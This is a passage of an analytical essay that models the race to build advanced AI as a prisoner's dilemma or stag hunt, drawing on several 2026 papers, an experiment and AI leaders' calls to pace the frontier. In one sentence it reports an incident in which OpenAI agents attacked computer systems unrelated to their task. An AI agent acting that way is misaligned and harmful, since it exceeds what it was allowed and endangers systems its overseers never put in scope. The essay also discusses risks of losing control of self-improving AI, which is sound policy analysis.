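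Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with the payoffs R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The off-diagonal cells of their printed table seem to list the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, they would make cooperation dominant, which contradicts the text. With the payoffs given here, the trust threshold is 1/(8 + 1), so a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than about 11%.

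That low figure depends on the numbers chosen. Katzke and Futerman say the threshold falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens, but this is not always true. If T were 9 and S were −7, the gap would still be 9 points, but the threshold would be 89%.

In another of their examples, the threshold is high. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A state that cared only about survival would build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China wouldn't build superintelligence. If the risk of losing control were 50%, it would need to be more than 50% confident.

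The strength of their case therefore depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. The three dangers they describe are reasons to put the risk well above 10%, although they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

They also argue that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect, since neither state would want to cheat if it trusted the other even a little. They think two states might need to do little more to avoid a race than show each other they were rational. But mistrust can make rational states race too, so each would also have to know that the other feared the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about a voluntary halt. They argue that each side would carry on because it feared the other's secret work, and that militaries want the capabilities a halt would forbid. Verification would help with the first problem, which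 is one of assurance, but not the second.

### The sliver of hope

Many people accept that a race is dangerous but still want to race. Grace reconstructs a conversation with friends who argue that if a rival is going to build powerful AI anyway, humanity has at least a small chance of surviving. If it does, they say, the whole future would depend on who won, so even a small difference between the two sides' values would make racing worthwhile.

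In a stag hunt, a player that is certain its rival will race should race too. Grace replies that the players have other options, such as putting their effort into safety research that a rival may use. Her friends answer that the rival might ignore much of that research, and might also use its victory to impose foolish or harmful values permanently.

To test this, she built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. One of her cases looks at first like a clear reason to race:

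- Without safety work, AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- The rival puts everything into speed.
- A side that puts everything into safety cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to zero.
- Half of its safety work benefits the rival.
- The rival has a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome even if its AI is safe, while one's own side never would.

Putting everything into safety is still the best choice in this case. In a simplified calculation, an ideal future is worth 1, doom 0, and a mediocre future 0.05 if it is mildly good or −0.05 if it is mildly bad. A reckless victory is worth about 0.86 to a side if it wins and about 0.82 if its rival wins, so if both race, the average is 0.84. If the side works only on safety, the rival wins with an AI that is halfway to being fully safe, and the outcome is worth about 0.88.

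The result changes if the rival is less willing to use the safety research or more likely to misuse its victory. In the simplified version, racing becomes better than working only on safety if less than about 18% of the safety work reaches the rival, or if the rival's chance of spoiling a safe outcome is above 13% rather than 5%. People who strongly distrust a rival government may well put that chance higher. Grace says her models are probably not very good, but they do show that a racing rival is not always a sufficient reason to race.

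She also questions how hard it would be to negotiate an end to a race. If the United States is racing only because it fears China, China is in a good position to propose that both slow down. As evidence that restraint is possible, she points to human cloning and genetic modification, which countries have barely pursued even though they might make a country more competitive. The comparison is useful but limited, since neither technology seemed likely to give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage.

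### Racing without a race

Even if racing is bad for a country, it may be good for the people who decide whether to race. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace pointed out that most people have little at stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame or fortune may care a lot. A company's leaders could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while the public would gain from restraint whatever happened. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint first and be clumsier.

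Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds to the objection that AI companies say they are racing and are plainly moving fast. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament, so their strategy is a mistake. People use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments hold only if speed serves the racers' interests.

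She also pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that sees its rivals pulling in their horses learns that they expect treasure, but it still has to find out what is inside its own.

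## What the answer depends on

Nearly all the tables so far give both players the same payoffs, as if neither were ahead. But one developer usually leads, and its reasons to race can be quite different from those of a developer that is behind.

### Who is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, one of which may have a lead. A state that holds back will build a completely safe AI if it wins. A state that races is more likely to win, but its win has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper bases that figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

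When the first-mover advantage is the largest the model allows, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states. C is the weight a state gives to catastrophe compared with winning. Grace varies the probability of doom, but Roussel and colleagues keep it fixed and vary C.

Let p be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Another parameter, σ, sets how much luck matters. With σ = 0.1, their formulas reduce to two conditions:

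- If its rival holds back, a state should hold back too when C > 5.18(1 − p) − 1.
- If its rival races, a state should still hold back when C > 19.73(1 − p) − 1.

For two equal states, p is one half and the cutoffs are about 1.6 and 8.9. The game changes as C passes each of them:

| Weight C | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Stag hunt |
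| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Holding back is dominant |

When C is 3, the trust threshold is about 48%.

Now give one state a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale of capability. Its p rises to 88%, and its rival's falls to 12%. If C is still 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard holds back | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.45, 0.15 |
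| Leader races | 0.39, −0.41 | 0.30, −0.35 |

Holding back is dominant for the leader, which will probably win anyway and has no reason to risk a catastrophe. Racing is dominant for the laggard, whose chance of winning rises from 12% to 38% if it races. The only equilibrium is therefore for the leader to hold back while the laggard races. None of the symmetric games has this result. In chicken, one player also gives way, but it could be either one.

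The remedy is different too. By racing, the laggard gains only 0.03 and leaves the leader 0.43 worse off, so the leader could offer the laggard a small share of the benefits in return for restraint, and both would be better off. Trust also matters less. If C rises above about 3.6, the laggard prefers to hold back as long as the leader does, and it can expect the leader to do so because holding back is dominant for the leader. Two equal states with the same C would still need to trust each other.

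The cutoffs depend heavily on other assumptions. For equal states, doubling σ lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, and cutting the first-mover advantage by 30% lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the states always builds superintelligence, so σ is better understood as luck, though they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They also assume that holding back removes the danger completely. If careful development still carried some risk, restraint would be worth less.

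Weak experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, put them in pairs and had each play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, players chose Safe to move one step forward or Unsafe to move one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

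Each round also paid a small amount, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock. The prize and the setback change the game as a whole. Over nine rounds, players who never change their choice can expect:

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Order of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

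But players could also choose Safe in some rounds and Unsafe in others. Against a rival that always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize at little risk. The expected payoff from doing this was 103 when the maximum risk was 60% and 99 when it was 90%, compared with 59 for staying safe. At the two higher risks, the full game was therefore a dilemma: both players did better if both stayed safe, but each was tempted to play an Unsafe round. Players in the model of Armstrong and colleagues are similarly tempted to reduce safety a little at a time.

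The results did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The result about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and its rival had chosen Safe, the player was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if it was ahead.

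A stronger pattern was that players responded to each other. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players in a stag hunt would behave this way, but people often copy each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma too. A player who finished behind could not suffer a setback, so a trailing player also had a good reason to gamble, however they felt about losing. Because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, the experiment cannot show how people behave when one side's risk endangers both.

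Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to their rival's choices and to being behind. Some could recite the rules but misjudged the state of the race or the expected payoffs, and presenting the same game differently could change a model's choices. These results are therefore a poor guide to how AI companies or governments would act.

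### What rivals can see

A developer can match a rival's restraint only if it can tell whether the rival is holding back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each firm's capability advances at a speed between 0 and 1, and a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means advancing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

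A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the actual risk does. They compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is the only one of the two that can last. Racing adds 1 − g to each firm's speed, and this expression is how much faster profits grow when both firms race. If the hazard is lower, both firms prefer a race to pacing, so the situation is a deadlock.
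- Above (1 − g)α, an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium. This is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is higher, a firm gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For each unit of current profit, two level firms get 0.400 if they pace and 0.345 if they race. A firm that starts slightly ahead gets 0.345 by racing. If it slows down and lets its rival catch up, it gets 0.370 if the rival then paces and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. So it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace.

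Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing would also be easier if firms cared about harm to others, since in the model they count only their own lost profits. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, a leader will keep racing, because it would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up. Firms are therefore more likely to agree to pace if they start early. They would also have to agree on where the threshold is, which the model takes as known.

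The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a model and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that it will keep.

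A long enough delay turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees the other racing. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the payoffs are:

| Delay | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.284 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.410 | 0.345 | 0.258 | Prisoner's dilemma |

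The unit of delay is the time a racing firm takes to raise its capability by 1. The change comes at a delay of about 0.61, or about 0.20 if the hazard is 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because the two models differ in how often teams make choices. Teams in the older model choose their safety levels only once, so information can only show them how much they stand to gain by cutting corners. In the newer model, firms keep responding to each other and can use information to catch a rival that breaks its side of the bargain. Evaluators might be able to confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how far ahead it is.

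### What the players want

During 2026, many leading figures in AI said publicly that they wanted the option of going slower. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released in late July (Fortune, 2026), called on the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. By mid-September, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

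In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others.

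Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too, according to a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Murphy reported that Elon Musk also supported the call (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026), and Fudenberg and Koh write that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did as well.

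Commentators disagreed about what this support meant. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in July, because no company could risk slowing down alone, but that is also true of a stag hunt. If the executives meant what they said, they prefer a joint slowdown to a race, so they rank R above P, which rules out deadlock. They also will not slow down alone, so they rank P above S, which rules out chicken. Their statements are therefore consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

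The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt if a developer would still race even when it was sure its rivals had stopped. No developer has been in that position, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of Amodei's reasons suggest that he would hold back. He worries that AI systems that build better AI systems could outrun people's ability to control them. He also cites an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Both dangers would exist even if only one company were racing. Amodei also says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In the games' terms, R has risen because developers could make better use of a slowdown.

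Other evidence is harder to interpret. Amodei says developers could do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader may like an agreement that preserves its lead, even if it would keep racing while its rivals slowed down, given the chance. This explains Altman's position less well, since Karpf describes his company as losing to Anthropic, but a company that is behind might also want a slowdown to stop the leader from pulling further away.

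In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa responded to an earlier Anthropic proposal by saying he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed, and that Musk would never slow down. Musk later supported pacing, but that doesn't show he would slow down, because a company that planned to race in secret would also say it supported pacing.

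Actions that would make secret racing harder are better evidence. Letting in evaluators does relatively little harm to an honest company, but it could ruin the plans of a company that meant to cheat. Anthropic's decision to let them in without waiting for its rivals is therefore some evidence that it has the payoffs of a stag hunt, provided the evaluators can see its most advanced work and tell outsiders if it speeds up. Support for binding laws is less informative. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improving AI. Players in either game would want such a law, whether to enforce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma or for reassurance in a stag hunt. A better test would be whether a company sought loopholes for itself, since a loophole is useful only to a company that would race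 while the others held back.

China's choice is even harder to predict. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but the polls they cite are mostly American, and the new safety institutes they describe are in Western countries and South Korea. They also mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American critics of a ban used this as evidence that China would keep racing. But Wu's American rivals were racing too, so one would expect such a plan in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a stag hunt without trust. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai explains Anthropic's argument that self-improving AI could leave governments too little time to intervene. So Chinese scholars are aware of the danger, but their government,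 which ultimately decides whether Chinese companies hold back, may weigh it differently.
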